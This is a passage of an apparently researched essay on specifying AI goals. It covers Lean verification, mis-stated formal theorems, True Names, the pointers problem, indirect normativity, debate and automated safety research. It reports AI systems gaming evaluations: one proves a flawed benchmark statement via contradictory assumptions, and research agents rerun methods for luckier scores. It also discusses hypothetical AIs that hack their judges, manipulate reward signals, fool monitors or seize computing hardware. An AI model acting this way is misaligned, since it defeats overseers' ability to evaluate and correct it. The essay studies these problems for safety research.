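operations, for some positive constant c. A polynomial such as n^k equals e^(k × log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually grows larger than any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

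Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that both companies' proofs passed Lean. Aaronson says this certifies them well beyond the standard that journals normally require. Mathematicians can therefore trust the theorem without trusting the AI's motives or even being able to read the proof. When Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, for example, it wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

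Researchers can also use Lean to test AI systems on questions nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem and formal verification of every solution. It found that a current system can solve some of them on its own.

These results are good evidence against the claim that evaluation goals always fail. However, the kernel's rule is more reliable than the program that applies it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a bug in Lean, since fixed, once let a false proof pass. Lean now comes with an extra checker that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked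 it to.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

An exact evaluator can still be given the wrong question. Lean decides whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't decide whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

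This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure may lead someone to notice the zero.

A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a competition problem about an infinite word that repeats after N letters and no sooner. The Lean version didn't exclude repeating after zero letters, which every word does, so no word could meet the assumptions. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, and an AI proved the statement by pointing out the contradiction. Lean correctly accepted the proof, but the AI hadn't solved the competition problem.

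Zero also caused an error in a Lean version of one of Erdős's problems, as *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) reports. People who write "number" often mean a positive number and don't think to say so.

Such errors are common even among experts. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, started by Google DeepMind. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't have the intended meaning. In at least 83% of these cases, the original statement in ordinary language was accurate and the mistake came from translating it into Lean. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, which mainly reveals wrong statements.

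This is a mild version of what Turner fears. A strong search finds the gap between what people wrote and what they meant. In mathematics, somebody reads the suspicious proof and corrects the statement, and only some computing is wasted. If a factory AI found a similar gap in a definition of diamond, the designers might not notice until it had built the wrong thing.

Mathematicians can reduce the risk by agreeing on a statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* reports that statements already in the collection helped confirm two major results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem. It also says OpenAI used the collection's statement, with only minor technical changes, for its 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

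Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof it wrote in ordinary language. If they are right, Lean hasn't certified the written argument, but this doesn't cast doubt on the formal theorem, which needs only one valid proof. They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This rules out a program that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent a careful reader from checking one particular statement.

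Checking a statement can be a lot of work, though. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that an AI system formalised in 2026, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional cases, the sporadic groups. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system could prove it. The post also cautions that about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

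Sometimes the original question is vague too. When an AI solved Erdős's problem 728 in January 2026, nobody was sure which version Erdős had intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how people on an online forum agreed on the likely meaning, which the proof checker couldn't have determined. An AI then extended the proof to cover that meaning.

### True Names

Wentworth hopes that alignment researchers can find definitions as reliable as those in mathematics. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, he calls such a definition a *True Name*, meaning a mathematical formulation of a concept that still works as intended when someone optimises hard against it.

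He contrasts this with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny useless ones. When they rewarded total weight, it made nails like lumps of steel.

His example of a True Name involves an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. Its designers don't want anyone to learn the device's internal signals from the radio signal. They could make sure the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, but a listener could still recover information by using more complicated statistics.

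For a simple case, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device leaks Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of X × Y, so the correlation is zero. But a listener who receives 0 knows that X was 0, and one who receives 1 knows that it wasn't. The designers should have measured *mutual information*, which is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

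The sum over all pairs of values is about 0.92 bits here, out of the 1.58 bits needed to identify X. Mutual information is zero only if P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) for every pair. Receiving Y then never changes the probability of any value of X, so no listener, however clever, can learn anything about X from the radio.

Zero mutual information between the secret and the radio signal is a True Name for "the radio reveals nothing". It rules out learning the secret through any analysis of the signal, but it doesn't cover other methods, such as bribing an engineer or measuring the device's power supply. Lean's kernel is likewise an exact check only of proofs.

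Wentworth admits that people can succeed without a True Name. Markets and reputation led to good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of either. But people have also made many disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption, and he worries that with advanced AI they would discover their mistakes too late. He would like a True Name for human values, if there is one, but would settle for a "pointer" from which an AI could work out the definition, or for a True Name of something else, such as "do what I mean".

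Sceptics doubt that most concepts have True Names. It is hard to imagine the True Name of a crab or a ghost. An exact theory can also fail to tell people what they want to know in practice. The Standard Model of particle physics covers the physics behind protein folding, but biologists still needed AlphaFold, a trained neural network, to predict how proteins fold. One answer is that heat and motion also looked like messy collections of facts until physicists found the right theory. These examples are encouraging, but people more easily remember the concepts that became precise than the ones that didn't.

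*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values can't be turned into a mathematically defined utility function, because they are very complex and mostly implicit. They come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times, and different situations activate different ones. This is a good reason not to expect a short formula, but it doesn't prove that no function exists, since a neural network with billions of parameters is also a mathematically defined function. Nobody could write such a function by hand or check it by reading, though, so it would lack the main advantage of a True Name.

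### The pointers problem

Diamonds seem easier to specify than values, because chemists can define them. But most of what people want in the physical world is neither a formula nor something they directly observe. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth points out that people care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are *latent variables*, parts of a person's model of the world that the person infers from what they see and hear. For example, someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to actually be living happily, not just to believe it, even if they never find out.

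Wentworth represents a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u that depends on latent variables X. To help the person, an AI has to increase u(X) itself, not the person's estimate of it. But the variables X are part of the person's model of the world, and the AI may have a better model that doesn't contain them.

Suppose a woman lives downstream from the diamond factory and wants the river to be clean. In her model, the river is equally likely to be clean or dirty. A clean river looks clear 90% of the time and a dirty one 20% of the time. A clean river is worth 10 to her and a dirty one 0. If the water looks murky, she thinks there is an 11% chance that the river is clean, so she values it at 1.1. If the water looks clear, the chance is 82% and the value is 8.2. An AI that wanted to raise her estimate could secretly add a powder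 that makes mud sink.

An AI that wants the river to be clean has a different difficulty, because its model includes the amounts of mud, bacteria and lead in the water but has no variable called "clean". In every river the woman has known, these amounts rose and fell together, so her past choices don't show which of them she cares about. The factory can now remove some of these pollutants without the others. A filter would remove the mud and bacteria, and a chemical treatment would remove the bacteria and lead.

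| What "clean" might refer to | Value of the filter | Value of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| No mud | 10 | 0 |
| No bacteria | 10 | 10 |
| No lead | 0 | 10 |
| No mud, bacteria or lead | 0 | 0 |

If the four meanings are equally likely, each plan is worth 5, and better measurements of the river wouldn't help the AI choose. Doing both plans would be worth 10 under every meaning in the table. That is sensible when the AI has the resources, but it depends on the table including what the woman meant, and she might have been thinking of something it leaves out, such as fish.

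Asking people what they want can give misleading answers. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of those worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only when a picture shows a news report about it. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its actions, but they can't predict all the effects of an action, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions. Someone from before modern science, for example, couldn't have given an informed opinion on genetic engineering.

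Watching people's behaviour also doesn't reveal everything they care about. A person may care about the happiness of strangers they can never affect, so none of their choices will show this concern.

Some goals refer to things that don't exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, for example, no fact about the world would satisfy the wish. Wentworth thinks some other concepts do refer to something real. The word "tree" refers to a pattern found in many places, and even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict others. The direct translator in the vault problem relies on the AI's model matching people's concepts in this way.

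The pointers problem affects direct goals more obviously than evaluation goals. An AI that wants a clean river must have something in its model that counts as a clean river, whereas an AI that wants the woman to report that the river is clean needs only her words, which are much easier to identify. This helps explain why designers use evaluations even though they want something else.

### What happens to a goal when concepts change?

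An agent can run into the same problem with its own goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to things in its *ontology*, its account of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc calls an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

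Defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations avoids the crisis, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the theory changes. AIXI does this by maximising reward, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent may try to manipulate the reward signal.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Suppose the agent's old utility function U₀ rates the states of its old model. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. The new utility function is then

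U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U₀(t)

To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps between the two models, one in each direction, that make the models agree as closely as possible. Predicting the effect of an action directly should give nearly the same answer as translating the state into the other model, predicting the effect there and translating back. The two models should also predict similar observations. The program measures disagreement by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

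De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that there are five squares. The best result of ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second and the fourth with the old third. The middle square was divided almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, which seems right.

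The goal in this test is unusually easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second square, the same map would assign 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the middle one. It isn't clear whether those values are right, or whether there is a right answer. The method preserves the agent's predictions, but a goal might depend on a distinction that barely affects them. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

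Diamonds raise these questions too. Suppose the factory AI starts with nineteenth-century chemistry, in which all carbon atoms are identical, and aims to maximise Yudkowsky's count. It then discovers that about one carbon atom in a hundred has an extra neutron, which makes it slightly heavier. Its old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made from heavy carbon counts. Chemists call both kinds carbon, and a map based on predictions would probably treat them as the same, because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. That map would give the wrong count for a collector who wanted only the light kind.

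The idea of a covalent bond is harder to translate. In quantum physics, a bond is a pattern in how electrons spread around neighbouring nuclei, and it weakens gradually as the nuclei move apart, so the AI needs a cut-off to count bonds. A jeweller can ignore the cut-off because the carbon atoms in ordinary diamonds are clearly bonded. But an AI that maximises the count has a reason to look for the material that is easiest to make and still meets the standard, much as Shah imagined it saving energy by allowing impurities. If the cut-off is slightly wrong, the AI could fill the factory with something that no chemist would call diamond. An AI that aimed for clear examples of diamond would depend less on the exact cut-off.

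### Would other minds share our concepts?

Wentworth's main hope is that capable agents will converge on similar concepts, because the world makes some concepts more useful than others. He explains this *natural abstraction hypothesis* in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The hypothesis has three parts: many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, people mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions come mainly from information that remains relevant far away.

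A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but about six numbers describe where it is and which way it is facing. Someone across the room can use those numbers to predict what the bottle will do, and isn't affected by the vibrations of its molecules. If human values depend on objects like this, an AI can search among preferences about bottles, trees and people, which are far fewer than all the possible preferences about quantum fields.

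Wentworth supports the third part with what he calls the telephone theorem. If things directly affect only their neighbours, information stays relevant over a long distance only if it is conserved almost perfectly along the way. Suppose that in the children's game of telephone, each person has a 10% chance of reversing a yes-or-no message. After n people, the message is right with probability ½ × (1 + 0.8ⁿ). After 20 people, this is about 50.6%, barely better than a guess. If nobody makes mistakes, the message is still right after a million people.

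The theorem is about information, and Wentworth said in the interview that his mathematics didn't yet address which agents would use the same abstractions. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that different information can survive in different directions. Two agents on opposite sides of the house might therefore form different ideas of what was going on inside, and so might agents with different senses or purposes.

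*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that intelligence has to focus on what is relevant, and that for living things this depends on what has mattered to them in the past. Organisms need energy and materials to stay alive, whereas AI has no such drive. So an AI might agree with people about objects such as bottles but not about categories such as danger or comfort. This argument is weaker for language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up human categories without sharing human needs.

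Recent work in mathematics offers some indirect evidence about whether AIs form the same concepts as people. After an early look, Aaronson thought the Anthropic and OpenAI proofs of VP ≠ VNP used similar techniques. Reviewers for *Formal Conjectures* now use language models to compare Lean statements with the original problems and flag possible differences, which suggests the models understand a good deal of what mathematicians mean. But all these systems learned from human mathematics, so their agreement doesn't show that an independent mind would form the same concepts.

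The errors in formal statements also show that people can share a concept without sharing an exact definition. Mathematicians who understood the problems still forgot to exclude zero. They could see the mistake once somebody pointed it out, so they must have had a better idea of the problem than they had written down. If AI systems share concepts of this kind, designers could refer to diamonds without listing every condition. But borderline cases could still cause trouble if the AI searches for them.

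Convergence between the AI's concepts and people's also wouldn't determine which concept the AI adopts as its goal. A system that understands diamonds as people do will probably understand inspectors, cameras and approval too, and its goal could be based on one of those instead.

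## Can the verdict of an idealised judge define the goal?

Designers who can't define what they want might still be able to define a way of deciding it. When a gemmologist rates a plan by how many diamonds she expects it to make, she can be wrong, because the number it would make doesn't depend on her estimate. Some proposals instead define a good outcome as whatever a certain idealised judge would call good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity*.

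Yudkowsky (2004) proposed an early version, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as the goal of a very advanced AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as doing what people alive today would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act on these wishes only as far as most people would share them. For example, nearly everyone might still want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about much else.

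This would help with the woman downstream from the factory, who wanted a clean river but had never had to choose between removing mud and removing lead. The AI would try to work out what she would choose if she understood both. But Yudkowsky's proposal describes a target and doesn't give a formula that a programmer could type in. It is meant for designers who are already extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated goals.

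### From a definition to an action

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define such a goal precisely. He didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a post announcing the idea, he says that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on surviving it and leave what philosophy they can to someone with more time.

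The definition has three parts, a human H, a computer T and an output U:

1. The designers record a large amount of data about one person, including brain scans. They define H as the model of that person that an exhaustive search would find to explain the data.
2. They define T as an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. The mathematical definition of a Turing machine is enough for this.
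3. They define what happens when H can use T for as long as he likes. Christiano expects H to start by making himself pleasant surroundings and some colleagues, who might be copies of himself or people from simulated worlds like Earth.
4. When H and his colleagues have finished thinking, they submit a program. The number it returns is U.
5. The designers tell the AI to make U as large as possible.

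The AI can affect the result of this process even though nobody ever runs it, because H and his colleagues are free to simulate the outside world, including the AI, and to submit a program that returns a high number only if the AI behaves well. One commenter compared this to a trade. The people in the imaginary world care about the real one but can't act in it, so they get the AI to act well there in exchange for a high number, which is its only goal.

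The AI also has to choose an action without being able to calculate U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute exactly. Mathematicians still know a lot about that number. For example, about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime.

Suppose the factory AI can either install a filter that keeps lead out of the river or save the money and make more diamonds. It knows that H is a model of an ordinary person and that ordinary people object to lead in their water, so it thinks there is a 90% chance that U would be 0.9 with the filter and 0.3 without it, and a 10% chance of the reverse. The expected U is 0.84 with the filter and 0.36 without it, so the AI installs the filter. If it were less sure, it could ask the people who live by the river, because their answers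 are evidence about what H would think.

One commenter doubted that an AI would get this far, and illustrated the doubt with a variation in which the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the scans. They define H as the model of whatever data produced the code. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the scans, so the definition picks out the same H and the same U. But the AI can't recover them, so it wouldn't know that H is human and would have no reason to think he objects to lead. The original definition gives the AI the scans, but working out from them how a person thinks could still take far more computing power than the AI has at first. Christiano later said that one of his basic concerns was whether an AI able to acquire power could reason about such an abstract definition.

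An AI in this position could be dangerous before it understood its goal, because it might try to work out what U is by taking over as much computing hardware as it could. One reply was that an AI clever enough to see that taking over the world would raise U could probably also see that H would want it to avoid doing harm. That is reasonable if the AI learns about people before it learns how to gain power, but the definition doesn't guarantee that it will.

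### A question and its answer

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval* uses a short stretch of real history in place of a brain model. A user receives a large file (the question) and later produces another file (the answer). The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, turn this into mathematics. An earlier draft, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, explains how the formula changes the question. The formula splits a possible world into the question file and everything else, replaces that file with another, and reads the answer from the new world as it did from the old one. In most other worlds this would return garbage, but the hope is that enough cases work for the real answers to stand out from the noise.

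In one description of the proposal, the files are a gigabyte each. If the user has only a day, she can work for that day and then write an answer that asks for another run, with her notes as the new question. A chain of 3,650 days would give her ten years of thought. At the end, the AI learns which utility function she thinks it should maximise. Like H, she does most of this thinking only hypothetically, but she has her own office and body, so the designers don't have to decide which parts of a person to model.

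### What the designers gain

If the verdict defines the goal, it can't be wrong about the goal. The largest possible error e is therefore zero, and an agent that maximises the verdict loses nothing. An AI could also keep its goal after adopting a new theory of physics, because H and T are mathematical objects and don't depend on what the world is made of.

But the designers wanted good outcomes, and the verdict is guaranteed to have zero error only when compared with itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that the designers have to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. Even small choices could matter. The designers might leave hunger out of the model because hungry people may be less generous, but people who have never been hungry may care less about those who are. If H would approve of one future after 100 years of thought and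 a different one after 1,000, at most one of those verdicts is what the designers hoped for, even though each is correct by its own definition.

Commenters on Christiano's proposal suggested many ways for H to go wrong:

- He might resent his confinement and give a bad answer out of spite.
- With unlimited computing power, he could amuse himself forever and never answer.
- His values could drift while he was still trying to set up a society that would keep them stable.
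- He and his colleagues might decide that selfishness is right, and tell the AI to look after them instead of living people.

Christiano added that H would soon realise he was hypothetical, which might change his views on how much hypothetical people matter.

One critic concluded that indirect normativity can't define human values, because people can already say how it might fail. To call a verdict a failure, they must have some other standard in mind. This seems right, and it means that the intended quantity is still separate from the verdict. The definition can still be useful, because H can know about the same dangers and has much more time than the designers to guard against them. It then works as a very good evaluator that could still be wrong.

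### Can a plan confuse its judge?

A verdict is even less convincing as a definition if the thing being judged can affect the judge. Turner and Baker imagine a group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years considering how many diamonds a plan would produce, then write down a number that becomes the plan's utility. Because human minds aren't secure and there are so many possible plans, Turner and Baker expect that some long plan would impair everyone who studied it, causing them to stop early and write down an enormous number. An AI that maximised the group's verdict would choose that plan, which would count as a complete success if the verdict defines the goal.

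Dai replied that a sensible judge would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before reading the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could assess the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner answered that the judge would still get hacked unless the whole procedure, from plan to grade, was perfectly robust.

Dai's precaution achieves more than this answer suggests. Nobody reads a plan during the first 4,999 years, so the AI's choice of plan can't corrupt the judge's preparation. Refusing to read long plans also leaves the AI fewer ways to fool him. Suppose that only one plan in 10^100 would fool the improved judge. There are about 10^301 plans that are 1,000 bits long, so about 10^201 of them would fool him. If he refuses to read anything longer than 100 bits, only about 10^30 plans are left, and probably none of them would. But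 he also rejects every good plan that needs more than 100 bits, and he may have no way of knowing how rare the dangerous plans are.

Dai's other reply removes the judges' need to understand the plan. Turner had rejected any AI that maximises what a simulated, superintelligent version of humanity would say about its plans. He made an exception for an AI that works out which program an altruistic and superintelligent branch of humanity would recommend, runs that program and shuts itself off, though he thought this had almost no chance of working in time. Dai pointed out that the simulated judges could produce the same result by working out the recommended program, X, and giving a score of 1 to the plan "run X, then shut down" and 0 to everything else. To score a plan, they would only have to compare two pieces of text, so there would be nothing for a plan to exploit.

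Turner said this was a good point and seemed right if comparing the text was enough. But the judges might need to know more about the AI, since a plan that appears to run X could run something dangerous if the AI reads it in a different programming language. He also wanted to be sure that a plan couldn't affect the judges before they looked at it, for example through the memory of the computer simulating them. He thought the judges would probably need to understand the AI's situation, so he tentatively kept his view that working out X directly is safer.

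The designers could deal with the language problem by fixing in advance how the AI's machine will interpret a plan. If they can do that, Dai's example is a counterexample in principle to Turner's narrowed claim that nobody knows how to get an unrestricted search over plans to return one that people want but couldn't have specified. The example works because the judges have already found the plan, so the AI's search only has to match it. Dai didn't offer the example as a realistic design.

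The same idea separates the formal proposals from the judges in Turner and Baker's story. Leake's user names a utility function before she has seen any of the AI's plans, so no plan can impair her, although her function could still contain errors that a strong search would find. Christiano's H is more exposed, and one commenter worried that the AI might act to make him define a U that is easy to maximise. Another replied that H should ignore the AI while he thinks, but H has to consider the AI's behaviour eventually, since otherwise U wouldn't depend on it.

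H would also be in danger if he searched possible futures for the best one. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an essay inspired by Christiano's proposal, describes terrible worlds that meet all of a searcher's criteria and appeal to anyone who inspects them. The essay's first example is a world designed by a malicious superintelligence, but it then explains that if such worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures will eventually reach one even without a designer. H could avoid this by building a future step by step instead, but he would have to recognise the danger before he began.

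### Guessing what the judge would say

Even if H's judgement were flawless, the AI would still have to guess what that judgement was. Its guess depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. Theorists often assume a *universal prior*, in which every possible explanation of the data is a computer program, and a program of L bits has a weight proportional to 2^(−L). A program 20 bits shorter than another therefore starts out about a million times more probable.

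Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that preferring simple descriptions can pick out the wrong thing. If the universe follows simple laws, the best description of a person's behaviour may be little more than a description of the whole universe, with nothing specific to that person. He saw a similar problem if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

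A further worry is that the prior is *malign*. One of the short programs might describe a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Suppose these beings guess that an AI elsewhere is using a universal prior, and arrange for their universe to output exactly the data that the AI has seen. Their program then explains the data as well as an accurate model of H does, much as the box and the camera explained Cohen's rewards equally well. If their program is also shorter, the AI will give it more weight. The beings could then output a false prediction of H's verdict, for example that he would want the AI to fill the world with something they like, and the AI would do this believing that it was following H.

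Leake's proposal may have the same weakness, since in one description it uses an ideal reasoner with a similar prior to model the user. Christiano also had doubts about an AI that assumes its environment is a random draw from a universal distribution. He expected a properly formulated decision theory to avoid the problem, and thought researchers would otherwise have to face it anyway. One commenter suggested letting the AI ask H which prior to use, but the AI can't consult H directly, so it would need a prior to predict his answer.

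This argument is very speculative. Nobody has shown that a program containing manipulative beings would be shorter than a straightforward model of a person, and an AI with limited computing power couldn't simulate whole universes to find out what they output. Still, any AI needs some prior, and errors in that prior are unusually hard to correct when the goal is a hypothetical verdict. An AI whose goal was to obtain diamonds could discover a mistake about a stone by testing it, but an AI whose goal was set by H's verdict could never observe what H would have decided.

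## Can stronger evaluators or weaker search make evaluation goals safe?

Designers can't consult an idealised judge, so they have to use a real evaluator, which will overrate some plans. They can improve the evaluator so that it overrates fewer plans, or limit the agent's search so that the agent is less likely to pick an overrated one.

### Improving the evaluator along with the agent

In many proposals, the evaluator improves at the same pace as the agent. If people can reliably supervise today's AI, it can help them supervise a slightly more capable one, which can then help them supervise the next. The score stays trustworthy as long as the agent at each step can't exploit the evaluator used at that step.

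The main reason for optimism is that judging is often easier than producing. A hard sudoku might take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes two methods that try to use this. In *iterated amplification*, people answer a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. A gemmologist who can't assess a whole factory plan could ask one AI assistant what the furnaces produce and another what the raw materials are for. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. If one claims that the factory will make diamonds, the other can point out that the plan orders forty tonnes of silicon, and the judge only has to understand that line.

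Turner and Baker reply that judging a plan isn't easier than producing one when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. For example, checking honest accounts is easier than preparing them, but checking a skilled fraudster's accounts may not be. They see no reason why this would change as the actor and the grader both became smarter. Designers could penalise the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses, but they would need a program that reads the actor's thoughts, and the actor might fool that program too.

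Debate is a partial answer, because the opposing AI should be about as good at spotting tricks as the first is at inventing them. But it may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits the claim into a thousand smaller ones, each saying that the number has no factor in a certain range. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know at least one of the thousand claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can't show the judge which claim is false.

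The proposed remedy is to have the second debater estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. If one claim in a thousand is false and neither debater can tell which, the second can assign each claim a 99.9% probability, and the first debater can't show that any particular estimate is far off. The second debater can then limit the reward for a false argument, but it may need more computing power than the first.

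### How well debate works in practice

Earlier debate experiments mostly tested judges who couldn't see a passage that the debaters could quote. Debate helped these judges more than it helped judges who could read the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from the quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. A strong model answered programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In some tests the strong model defended its answer alone, an arrangement called *consultancy*. In others, a critic could also agree or disagree.

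The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

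This is good evidence that a critic can help a weaker judge catch ordinary mistakes. But Elasky and colleagues didn't train the models to persuade the judge, so the experiment doesn't test Turner's claim about producers that optimise against their evaluator.

Results also depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), models that worked through their disagreements together helped the weakest judge 6.3% more than debate did, while two stronger judges did slightly better with debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with AI judges, all about scientific and technological discoveries. Debate led the people, but not the AI judges, to correct their mistakes. This is a problem for designers who want to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones.

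### Can AI help judge safety research?

If each generation of AI is to help supervise the next, it will eventually have to help judge research into whether the next one is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. An AI's mistakes may also look different from human ones.

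They also see a difficulty in combining evidence. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten pass it is one in ten billion. If a single blind spot causes all the errors, the chance is one in ten. Research by copies of one AI is likely to share blind spots, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing forms of debate have no good way of dealing with them. One of the four, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose debate in 2018.

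Two studies published in August 2026 tested different parts of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and complying with harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried to raise the models' scores on several public tests. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents hadn't seen.

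The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had worked on. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning score was also the highest of about 150 noisy ones, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had tried to exploit the noise by rerunning the same method for a luckier score.

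The quality of the evaluation seems to have mattered a lot. When agents worked on only one test for a fault, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. The main experiment used three to five tests, kept another one hidden from the agents, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

Most questions in safety research don't come with tests like these. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked in *TASTE* whether AI can tell which of two research proposals is better. An AI wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time afterwards on judgements they were confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart. They estimate that another researcher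 would agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models' scores were statistically hard to tell apart from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. A commenter on *TASTE* thought neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

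In these two studies, AI was better at producing safety research than at judging it, the opposite of what the optimistic argument would lead us to expect. The comparison isn't exact, because only the agents had tests to guide them. But a plan to improve evaluators along with agents depends on AI that can judge work when no test exists, and so far there is little sign that AI can do this.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

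The other approach is to accept that the evaluator has faults and make the agent less likely to exploit them. Designers could tell the agent to accept any plan that scores above some threshold, which is called *satisficing*. But Turner and Baker point out that a plan chosen at random from those above the threshold might still involve building a dangerous AI, since that is an effective way to get a high score.

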